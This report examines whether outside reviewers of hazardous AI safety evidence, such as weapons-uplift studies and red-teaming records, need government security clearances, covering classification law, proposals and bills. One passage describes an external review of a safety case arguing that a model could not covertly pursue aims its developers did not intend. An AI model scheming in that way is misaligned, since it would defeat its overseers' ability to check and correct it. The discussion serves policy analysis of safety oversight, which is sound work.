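# Security clearances and classified handling for reviewers of hazardous AI safety evidence

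## What is hazardous safety evidence, and what does it mean to classify it?

Hazardous safety evidence is evidence about the safety of an AI model whose disclosure could help someone cause mass harm. Companies that build the most capable models test whether a model would help a person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. The records of these tests often contain some of the help the testers were looking for. Governments have long classified knowledge of this kind, so that only people they have vetted may see it. Some proposals would extend this practice to AI by requiring outsiders who check a company's most dangerous evidence to hold a security clearance or work in government-approved rooms.

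*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of evidence. It describes Amazon's tests of a model, then unreleased, for uplift on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. The team had 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science write attack plans. One group used only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The team called uplift material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both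 new and revised plans. By that rule, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon added training data aimed at the weakness, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer met the threshold for material uplift.

The paper prints averages, test results and grading instructions. The underlying evidence is the plans themselves and 6,829 conversations with the model. Anyone who doubted the conclusion would have to read that evidence. It would also be useful to someone planning an attack, because it includes several hundred worked plans with experts' marks for each stage.

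### Why a summary is not enough

The Amazon result is the sort of finding a developer would put into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, which define "safe enough"; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the case is persuasive. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) puts the same burden of proof on developers, who would have to show a regulator that risks stay below thresholds the regulator has set.

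Here, a reviewer is a person outside the developer's team who checks and challenges its safety claims. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to verify selected pieces of evidence themselves, for instance by rerunning some of the tests. The Amazon study shows why. Specialists rated between 19 and 69 percent of the sampled output as expert-level instruction or better, depending on the weapon type. The highest figure was for the chemical domain, where the study found no material uplift. A one-line summary could accurately report either finding and leave out the other. A reviewer could judge whether a tenth of the scale is the right threshold only by reading the plans.

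McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that developers' public reports often omit much less sensitive information than that, including basic details of method. Their paper, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They give the example of OpenAI, which turned a published multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions for its o3 model. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders can only follow such changes if the developer documents them.

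Reviewers can find some flaws in a safety argument using only published material. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's public argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument assumed that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the best humans. The reviewers countered with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any attempt at concealment. But they could not see the underlying risk assessments, if those existed, or tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model. DeepMind had also published the tests themselves. A developer can hardly do that with weapons questions, so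 outsiders reviewing that kind of safety case would see the argument but none of the evidence. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, access to non-public material still depends on the developer's discretion.

### The kinds of hazardous evidence

Developers test for misuse in three main ways, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*: automated question sets, uplift trials like Amazon's, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model produce harmful output. Each method produces its own records. Developers also keep files on their safeguards and on software flaws their models have found, as well as threat models, which describe who might attack, by what route and with what resources.

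| Kind of evidence | What a reviewer learns | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and graded answers | Whether the questions cover the steps that matter, and whether the grading was right | Which questions are worth asking, with the correct answers marked |
| Transcripts from uplift studies | Whether the model gave help that a search engine did not, and whether participants pressed it hard enough | Plans that specialists thought promising, and the conversations that produced them |
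| Expert red-teaming reports | How far skilled testers pushed the model and what came out | Which approaches got an answer, and where an expert found the answer sound |
| Descriptions of safeguard weaknesses | Whether the defences would hold against a determined user | How to get past them |
| Unpatched software flaws | Whether a claimed hacking ability is real | A way into systems that nobody has fixed yet |
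| Threat models | Whether the developer tested for the right dangers and the right kind of attacker | Which routes experts consider feasible, and what usually stops people |

The rows differ in how long the danger lasts. A software flaw stops being dangerous once the owners of the affected systems patch it, and a safeguard weakness once the developer fixes it, but a sound weapons plan remains dangerous. The danger also depends on the level of detail. Companies openly name the broad threats they worry about, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, without causing harm, but more detailed information can be dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide what to restrict item by item, recording who could misuse the material, how and at what scale, and when to review the restriction.

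Safeguards are the clearest example of the sliding scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a cautious end, where a company gives evaluators a general list of its safety mechanisms and the categories of incident it tracks, and an open end, where it shares the thresholds that trigger its filters, the inner workings of its filtering classifiers, and its safety training data. Each step towards the open end lets evaluators test the safeguards more thoroughly, but would also tell anyone who stole the information more about how to beat them.

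Question sets pose a difficulty because the answers are needed to catch errors in the grading. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives an invented example in which a developer claims, based on 2,400 restricted prompts, that its model stays below a weapons threshold. The public learns that a panel found the claim adequately supported, with three minor gaps. The developer also admits that it never estimated how often the AI models grading the answers were wrong. Someone with the answers could estimate that error rate, but a reader of the public summary has to trust the panel's judgment that the gap is minor.

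Hazardous evidence is likely to take up more of each safety case as models improve. While a model is weak, its developer can make what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Much of the supporting record then consists of failed answers, from which an attacker can learn little. This argument is becoming harder to make. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that clear rule-outs might soon be "difficult or impossible". A developer in that position has to argue from its safeguards instead, so its safety case contains evidence that the model has the dangerous capability, along with an explanation of what keeps users from accessing it.

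McCaslin and colleagues recommend that when details are too dangerous to print, the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement on them. Most schemes for handling hazardous evidence are versions of this. They differ on who the third party should be and where it should be based, and clearances are relevant to that choice.

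### Classification, clearances and need to know

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted because its disclosure would damage national security. In the United States the rules come mostly from presidential orders, which, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains, lay down who may classify, at what levels, who may have access, and how information becomes declassified. Executive Order 13526, of 2009, has three levels, which differ by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

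- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

An executive order of 1982 already used the same three phrases. Expected damage alone does not make a document classifiable, since the order also requires, among other things, that the government own, produce or control the information.

A security clearance is a government decision, made after a background check, that a person may be given classified information up to a stated level. To see any of that information, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their task requires it. A reviewer with a Top Secret clearance who is assigned to examine one model's biological test results would therefore not be entitled to see another company's results, or even the cyber results for the same model.

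The work happens in rooms, and on computers and networks, that the government has approved for classified material. Nobody may take the material, or notes containing any of it, off the controlling agency's premises without permission. Organisations need their own approval, called a facility clearance. Despite its name, it applies to the company or institute rather than a building, and determines whether that organisation may have access to classified information. A private employer generally needs one before its staff can hold clearances for classified contract work, so a small non-profit evaluator without one could employ well-qualified people and still be unable to take the job.

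Controlled unclassified information ranks below the classified levels but may be shared only under set rules. It includes certain law-enforcement records and export-controlled technical data. Its users need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, so it may suit evidence that is too sensitive to publish but not sensitive enough to classify.

The three tiers of the British system are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Its main higher clearances are Security Check and Developed Vetting, and it has a facility clearance for companies. The marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is the closest equivalent to controlled unclassified information.

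### Company secrets

A developer may mark a red-teaming report "confidential", which is also the name of the lowest US classification level, but company confidentiality rests on contracts and trade-secret law. The company decides who can read the report, can change its mind, and can sue a person who breaks the agreement. The government decides who can read classified information. A company cannot show it to an uncleared board member or academic, however much it trusts them, and a person who leaks it may go to prison. Information usually becomes classified because an official classifies it. The main exception is Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear-weapons information, which covers such information from its creation, whoever creates it.

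METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked with unclassified company secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. The companies could agree to this because the secrets were theirs, but they would have had no power to do so if the information had been classified.

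Information can also be commercially sensitive without being dangerous to the public, or the reverse. A training recipe may be very valuable to a competitor but useless to a terrorist, while the opposite may be true of a set of questions about weapons. A single safety case will usually contain some of both kinds of information. A developer that withholds a page on safety grounds may also have commercial reasons, and an outsider cannot tell whether it does without seeing the page.

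### The dispute

Supporters of cleared review argue that vetted people in approved rooms are less likely to leak, and that they can compare a model's answers with what governments know about real weapons and attackers, knowledge unavailable to uncleared reviewers. But a clearance requirement excludes nearly all foreign nationals and many of the people who know AI systems best, and a cleared reviewer often cannot explain a verdict to anyone outside, so the public cannot check it. The US government has already moved some way towards secrecy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register) directs agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The same month, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the Commerce Department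 body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing its findings on them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". Liu proposes that government-sponsored research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, check the evaluation standards from inside the classified system. Liu does not ask for the benchmarks to be made public.

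## Who proposes cleared or classified review, and what would each proposal do?

The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the clearance: government testers, outside reviewers, government-sponsored research centres, the developer's own staff or a regulator's staff. Most of the published texts are about letting testers use secrets the government already holds, and few deal directly with preventing leaks of a developer's hazardous evidence.

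### Government experts test the models

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) briefly argue for mandatory government testing of AI safeguards, which they compare to the safety assessments a nuclear reactor must pass before it operates. They write that government has to be involved, especially since "much of the knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction is classified". Officials would run controlled evaluations to find out whether a model could help non-experts create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or make the work much easier for experts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think manual testing is good enough for estimating the risk.

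The argument is about what testers know. It gives no reason to think that outside reviewers leak, and it does not show that everyone who reads a safety case needs a clearance. The passage also does not cover what testers should publish. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the government to license models. They write that best practice changes every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather presume developers partly responsible when someone misuses a model to cause serious harm.

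The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of "standardized and classified testing and evaluation of advanced AI systems". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers developers whose systems cross a threshold of computing power. They would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

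The bill gives no reason for classifying the tests. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data for overseeing AI. Each developer would receive a formal report on its own model, and Congress would receive an annually updated plan for permanent federal oversight, with a summary of the test results. The department would not have to publish either document.

A narrower House bill from July 2026 covers only nuclear weapons. It would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to establish an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program" (American Institute of Physics, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, 2026). NNSA has already tested AI models in a classified setting, so the bill would give such work a basis in statute.

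### Cleared outsiders read the classified part

A developer could also publish part of its safety case and let cleared outsiders read the rest. This design is the closest to ordinary expert review, but no proposal sets it out in detail. The nearest text is a clause in the same U.S. Senate bill, which would require the Energy Department to arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments" as far as feasible, "to maintain transparency and reliability".

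The clause does not specify who the third parties are, who would choose and pay them, or whether they would read the developer's own evidence or only run new tests. Since their assessments would be classified and the bill requires no public report, the transparency could extend only to officials, Congress and perhaps the developer.

Proposals for safety cases do not fill the gap. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to prove to a regulator that their risks are acceptably low, and offer an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons. A developer could hardly show that it met such a threshold without hazardous evidence. Their section on information security covers preventing theft of model weights and similar material from the developer, ideally with government officials checking those defences. They do not mention clearances or classified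 handling, or discuss how the regulator's own staff should read and store dangerous evidence.

### Government-sponsored research centres do the testing

The most detailed proposal is Mingyan Liu's, which appears in full in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Liu wants to change how agencies apply Executive Order 14409. Under the order, giving the government early access to a covered frontier model is voluntary for developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Covered models are those that pass a classified threshold for cyber capability.

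Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are research institutes that universities or non-profits usually run with federal money, and whose contracts limit the outside work they can accept. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The process would have five steps:

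1. The agencies named in the order, including the National Security Agency (NSA), write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns it to a centre, and the developer gives that centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model against the benchmarks on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. The centre sends its sponsoring agency a classified report on its methods and results. For each benchmark it concludes that the model "exceeds threshold" or "does not exceed threshold", or that the result is "undetermined".
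5. The NSA's director reads the record and decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.

Liu worries that the NSA's double role could let mistakes go uncaught. If officials wrongly designate a model, its release is delayed with no gain in security. If they fail to designate one that needs safeguards, it is released without them. The proposal copies FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write a security report and an agency official makes the decision.

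Liu also argues that academics and ordinary contractors should not do the job because they lack the clearances and secure facilities. Liu rules out the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, because it has too little money and staff to finish many evaluations within the order's 30-day window and is not a national security agency. Liu roughly estimates that the research centres would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Each evaluation after the first year would therefore cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million.

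The centres would be independent of developers, but less so of the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four and includes the NSA, whose benchmarks they would apply. Liu accepts that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than an agency checking its own work. More seriously, none of the five steps lets a centre challenge the benchmarks. If the benchmarks left out an important kind of attack, a centre could apply them correctly and still report that a dangerous model fell below the threshold. Developers could not see the benchmarks, which Liu gives as one reason they may not volunteer.

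Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, might loosen the tie to the NSA. It would create a research centre for the Commerce Department to develop ways of measuring AI models and identify security risks. The centre could compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can.

Very little of Liu's process would be public, since the benchmarks and the centres' reports would stay classified. But Liu wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to covered models to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, would write the criteria after inviting public comments.

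### Agencies brief a developer's cleared staff

Security agencies know a good deal about how hostile groups break into networks but seldom tell private firms. Hendrycks and colleagues want the agencies to share this knowledge with AI developers through something like the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which serves the electricity industry. Their proposal would also change the law so that companies could check job applicants more thoroughly "before granting clearance". The company would grant this clearance, so it would be a form of employment vetting and would not entitle anyone to classified information.

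Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal aims to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from getting hold of model weights and research ideas, which they treat as the core secrets of AI. Their list of secrets does not include test results or red-teaming reports. They draw on the example of biological weapons, where people who handle dangerous protocols go through clearances and continuous monitoring because a published recipe can never be withdrawn. But they oppose requiring clearances across whole AI companies, arguing that many researchers would struggle to get one and that forcing them out would drive talent abroad.

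A handful of cleared employees might still help with safety evidence, because an agency could tell them which kinds of assistance matter most to real weapons programmes and the developer could then test for those. But the test questions, and perhaps the results, might reveal what the agency had told them. Outside reviewers would then need clearances too, so a briefing meant to improve a safety case could prevent most outsiders from checking it.

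Clearance requirements could also apply to companies that only use the models. Under Liu's plan, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would advise on these requirements as the government wrote its criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be public, so a power company or a bank could find out in advance whether it needed cleared staff.

### Regulators need clearance for certain files

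The EU AI Act already requires security clearances for some reviewers. *Article 78(3)* covers high-risk AI systems for biometrics, law enforcement or migration control when the provider is itself a law-enforcement, immigration or asylum authority, usually because it developed the system or had it developed. The provider keeps the technical documentation on its premises. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can see the documentation or obtain a copy immediately on request, but only through staff "holding the appropriate level of security clearance".

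The paragraph gives no reason for the rule, although the article as a whole is meant to protect, among other things, public and national security interests and classified information. The paragraph does not provide for publishing the files. It pairs the clearance with a right of immediate access, so a police force cannot refuse an inspection because its system is sensitive.

The rule does not cover the evidence that most concerns reviewers of frontier models, such as a company's records showing that its chatbot could help someone make a weapon, because those records are not the files of a police or asylum authority. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep company secrets, including source code, confidential, but it does not require a clearance. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The marked-up text in Osborne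 Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept the clearance sentence. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027.

### The case for open third-party review

People who favour open review want qualified outsiders to review hazardous evidence without a government clearance and the public to get a report at the end, but they do not want the evidence itself published. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and researchers from 26 other organisations, is the fullest account of how this could work. Private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, would get "deep, secure access to non-public information" and check a company's safety claims against it. A few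 members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If something was too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise it for them. Boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and everyone else a summary or redacted version. The executive summary does not mention clearances, but it notes that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems.

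The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

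Clearances do not move an audit up this scale, which measures how much the auditor can verify. A cleared team that spends 30 days testing one model could learn a lot about the model's hacking ability, but it would not learn whether the company maintains its safeguards after release or how managers decided the model was safe to sell.

Open review would still need strong security. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worked out what that might involve for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with help from 39 experts. They list seven kinds of risk from giving outside evaluators access, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends. They rate each risk for six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal workings, so that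 a company can match its precautions to what the evaluator sees. Some precautions, including need to know and time limits on access, come straight from classified work. The ratings rest on the participants' judgment, not on records of how often evaluators have leaked. Google, whose models outside evaluators test, supported the project.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill in Congress in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, the organisation would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish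 a summary and a redacted copy. It could keep dangerous details in a confidential annex, but the public version would have to describe what was missing and why. Commerce and the attorney general could read everything. If either of them, or a participating state attorney general, thought a redaction was too broad, Commerce would have to review it within 30 days.

The bill's sections on auditing and verification do not require anyone to hold a clearance. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, a developer could ban note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises, much as in a classified reading room. The permitted grounds for these restrictions include national security and public safety. In the more thorough six-monthly assessments, a developer may impose only security measures "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential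 business information, so a company that feared a leak of a weapons plan would have to argue that the plan was a business secret. Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation on its introduction. Like the other two bills, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The strongest case for open review is that contracts and physical precautions can protect hazardous evidence almost as well as a clearance can, without shrinking the pool of reviewers or hiding their conclusions. Much of a reviewer's work also doesn't involve weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists deliberate misuse as one of four categories of risk, alongside unintended model behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as addiction. Even supporters of government testing say the government is short of expertise or money.

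A nondisclosure agreement with a company does not give an auditor access to government secrets, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues raise about weapons knowledge. The auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests properly without knowing whether it had tested for the right things. The penalty for leaking is also lighter, usually a lawsuit instead of prison, which may not be enough when the document is a workable plan for an attack. Supporters of open review could accept government testing for questions that depend on classified knowledge and still oppose requiring clearances for everyone who reads the rest of the safety case. The harder disagreement is over the developer's own hazardous evidence, such as the plans and transcripts in the Amazon study, which does not depend on government secrets but would be dangerous if it leaked.

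| Who would hold the clearance | Closest text | What stays secret | Reason given | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Hendrycks and colleagues; U.S. Senate bill | Weapons knowledge and, in the bill, the tests | Much weapons knowledge is already classified | Neither text requires publication |
| Outside reviewers | One clause of the U.S. Senate bill | The reviewers' assessments | "Transparency and reliability" | No public report required |
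| Government-sponsored research centres | Liu, for the Federation of American Scientists | Benchmarks and test reports | The body that sets the standard should not also check it | Criteria for trusted partners |
| Developers' staff | Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose briefings and company vetting, not government clearances | Agencies' knowledge of attackers | Protecting model weights and research ideas | Not specified |
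| Regulators' staff | EU AI Act, Article 78(3), already law | Technical files of police, immigration and asylum authorities | Not stated in the paragraph; the article protects security interests | No provision for publishing the files |

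## Which of a private developer's evidence can be classified?

US officials cannot classify a company's safety evidence just because it is dangerous. They have two main legal routes. A presidential order lets them classify many kinds of sensitive information, but only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. The Atomic Energy Act also covers private information, but only when it concerns nuclear weapons or related materials and energy processes. Unless an agency was involved in the work, neither route covers most of the evidence that makes outside review difficult, such as the biological and chemical plans in the Amazon study.

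### The executive order and the government's role

Executive Order 13526 was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it (ISOO, 2026). Apart from the Atomic Energy Act, Congress has left the classification rules almost entirely to presidents (Lauren Harper, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute). A president could therefore loosen the order's conditions without a new law, although a new order could not override the First Amendment.

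Under the text in ISOO's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The official has written authority to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had it produced.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories. Those most relevant to AI are weapons of mass destruction, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and weaknesses in systems and infrastructure.
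4. The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

Hazardous evidence would usually meet the third and fourth conditions, so the second decides most cases. A company that tests its own model at its own expense produces information for itself, while a contractor that an agency pays to run the same tests produces it for the government. The case is harder when a developer volunteers its report to an agency, because the order does not define "control" and it is unclear whether holding a copy is enough. On a cautious reading, the agency could classify its own assessment of the report but could not make the developer treat the original as secret.

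A company's document can also fall under the order if it contains classified government information. Anyone who paraphrases or summarises such information in a new document has to carry the classification over. Test questions that drew on an agency's secret briefing could therefore be classified even though a company employee wrote them, as could a report that revealed the contents of a classified benchmark. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to read its safety case has a reason to keep tests based on government secrets separate from its own.

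The order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals a connection that the separate facts do not. This could matter for AI, because a model's most dangerous answer may be one that combines published information well. But the government must still own, produce or control the collection.

Even when all four conditions hold, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency could not, for example, lawfully classify a report to hide the fact that it had made mistakes in a test. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, or any information when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

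Outsiders would struggle to enforce that rule because the order gives private parties no rights enforceable in court. People with access to the information can challenge its classification. Anyone else can ask the agency for a declassification review, and appeal to a panel of senior officials if the agency refuses or takes more than a year to answer. Under ISOO's 2026 procedures, the panel can send an unanswered request back to the agency for another year. Someone who suspected that secrecy was hiding a faulty test of an AI model could wait more than two years for a first decision, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

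### Restricted Data and the SILEX case

The Atomic Energy Act applies to information regardless of who owns it. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the category covers it from its creation.

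The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) lets only the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary classify information that someone in the United States generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but it need not give details.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that information is born secret. Under the Act's definition, a private document could contain Restricted Data as soon as someone writes it, while the regulation suggests that its status does not change until the secretary signs. A developer would be unwise to rely on the regulation, because the Act outranks it and makes some disclosures of Restricted Data a crime.

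The government has publicly acknowledged using this power only once. In the 1990s an Australian company, Silex Systems, developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, and licensed it to USEC, an American enrichment company. The Energy Department classified parts of the process as Restricted Data in 2001, although it accepted that the information was privately generated. SILEX remained private property. A venture led by General Electric and Hitachi later took over the licence, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved its plan for an enrichment plant in North Carolina.

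SILEX shows that the government can classify commercial research it did not commission. But it is a single case about an enrichment process, which is close to the centre of the Act's subject matter. Nobody has publicly tested how the power applies to a chatbot transcript, where a private company's software produced the sensitive sentence and the employee who prompted it may not know whether it is true.

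### A nuclear test report

If a developer's own staff question a model about nuclear weapons and write up the results without any government involvement, the report fails the executive order's second condition. Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials would first ask what each passage is about. The regulations presume that basic physics, general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made and the generic effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are Restricted Data.

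If the information is new, the Energy Department's classification director then weighs several criteria, including whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish, whether it would help terrorists or other countries build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Because the developer is a private company, the secretary or deputy secretary also has to sign the decision.

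The developer may have duties before any of that happens. The regulations require anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data to have the Energy Department review it first. Uncleared employees often won't be able to tell which answers are sensitive. The Energy Department's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents, lists subjects and key words that should prompt a referral, but it is not meant to determine whether a passage is classified. It explains that the Act governs not only bombs but also weapons that release energy through radioactive decay, so the Energy Department might want to see the radiological plans from the Amazon study.

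Expert grading makes a transcript more sensitive. A model might assemble a partly wrong account of a nuclear weapon from public websites. Readers without nuclear training could not tell which parts were right, but a specialist's grades would tell them. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on suspected nuclear secrets in the open literature, because their comments could do more damage than the original publication. A cleared reviewer might therefore be unable to tell the public whether a model's answer was correct, even if every sentence in it came from the internet.

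A document containing Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date, and only the Energy Department can declassify it. A civilian reviewer would generally need the department's Q clearance to read Restricted Data at the Secret level. Officials may not use the category to withhold information that concerns only public health and safety. A finding limited to the fact that a safeguard had failed might qualify for that exception, but a transcript containing weapon details would not.

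### Biology and the H5N1 papers

A developer's biological uplift study falls outside the Atomic Energy Act. Under the executive order, an official could classify the study if an agency had commissioned it, because it would concern weapons of mass destruction and the damage from a leak would be easy to describe. If the developer had paid for the study and kept it in-house, the government would have no basis for classifying it.

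National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, sets a further limit. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Such research is to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the tool is classification. The directive thus discourages agencies from imposing informal secrecy on a university laboratory. It does not cover proprietary research, so it would not protect a developer's internal study, although it might protect identical work by a federally funded university team.

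Much of what a biology test measures is already in journals and textbooks, and researchers discuss models' general progress openly. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a public report from the RAND research institute, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed existing test results and found that many tasks no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. Anyone can publish a conclusion like that, but the transcripts from the difficult tasks are more likely to contain something an attacker could not easily find elsewhere.

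The government tried to handle a similar problem in 2011, with two papers about H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with US government funding, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board is a panel of outside experts and cannot block a paper.

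In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this, but wanted the government to find a way to pass the omitted details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Officials promised to create one. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year.

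Nobody ever set up a working channel for sharing the details. Someone would have had to decide which flu researchers and health ministries had a legitimate need for them, where to keep the material and how to stop recipients passing it on. Freedom-of-information law and export controls made the task harder, since many of the recipients would be abroad. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

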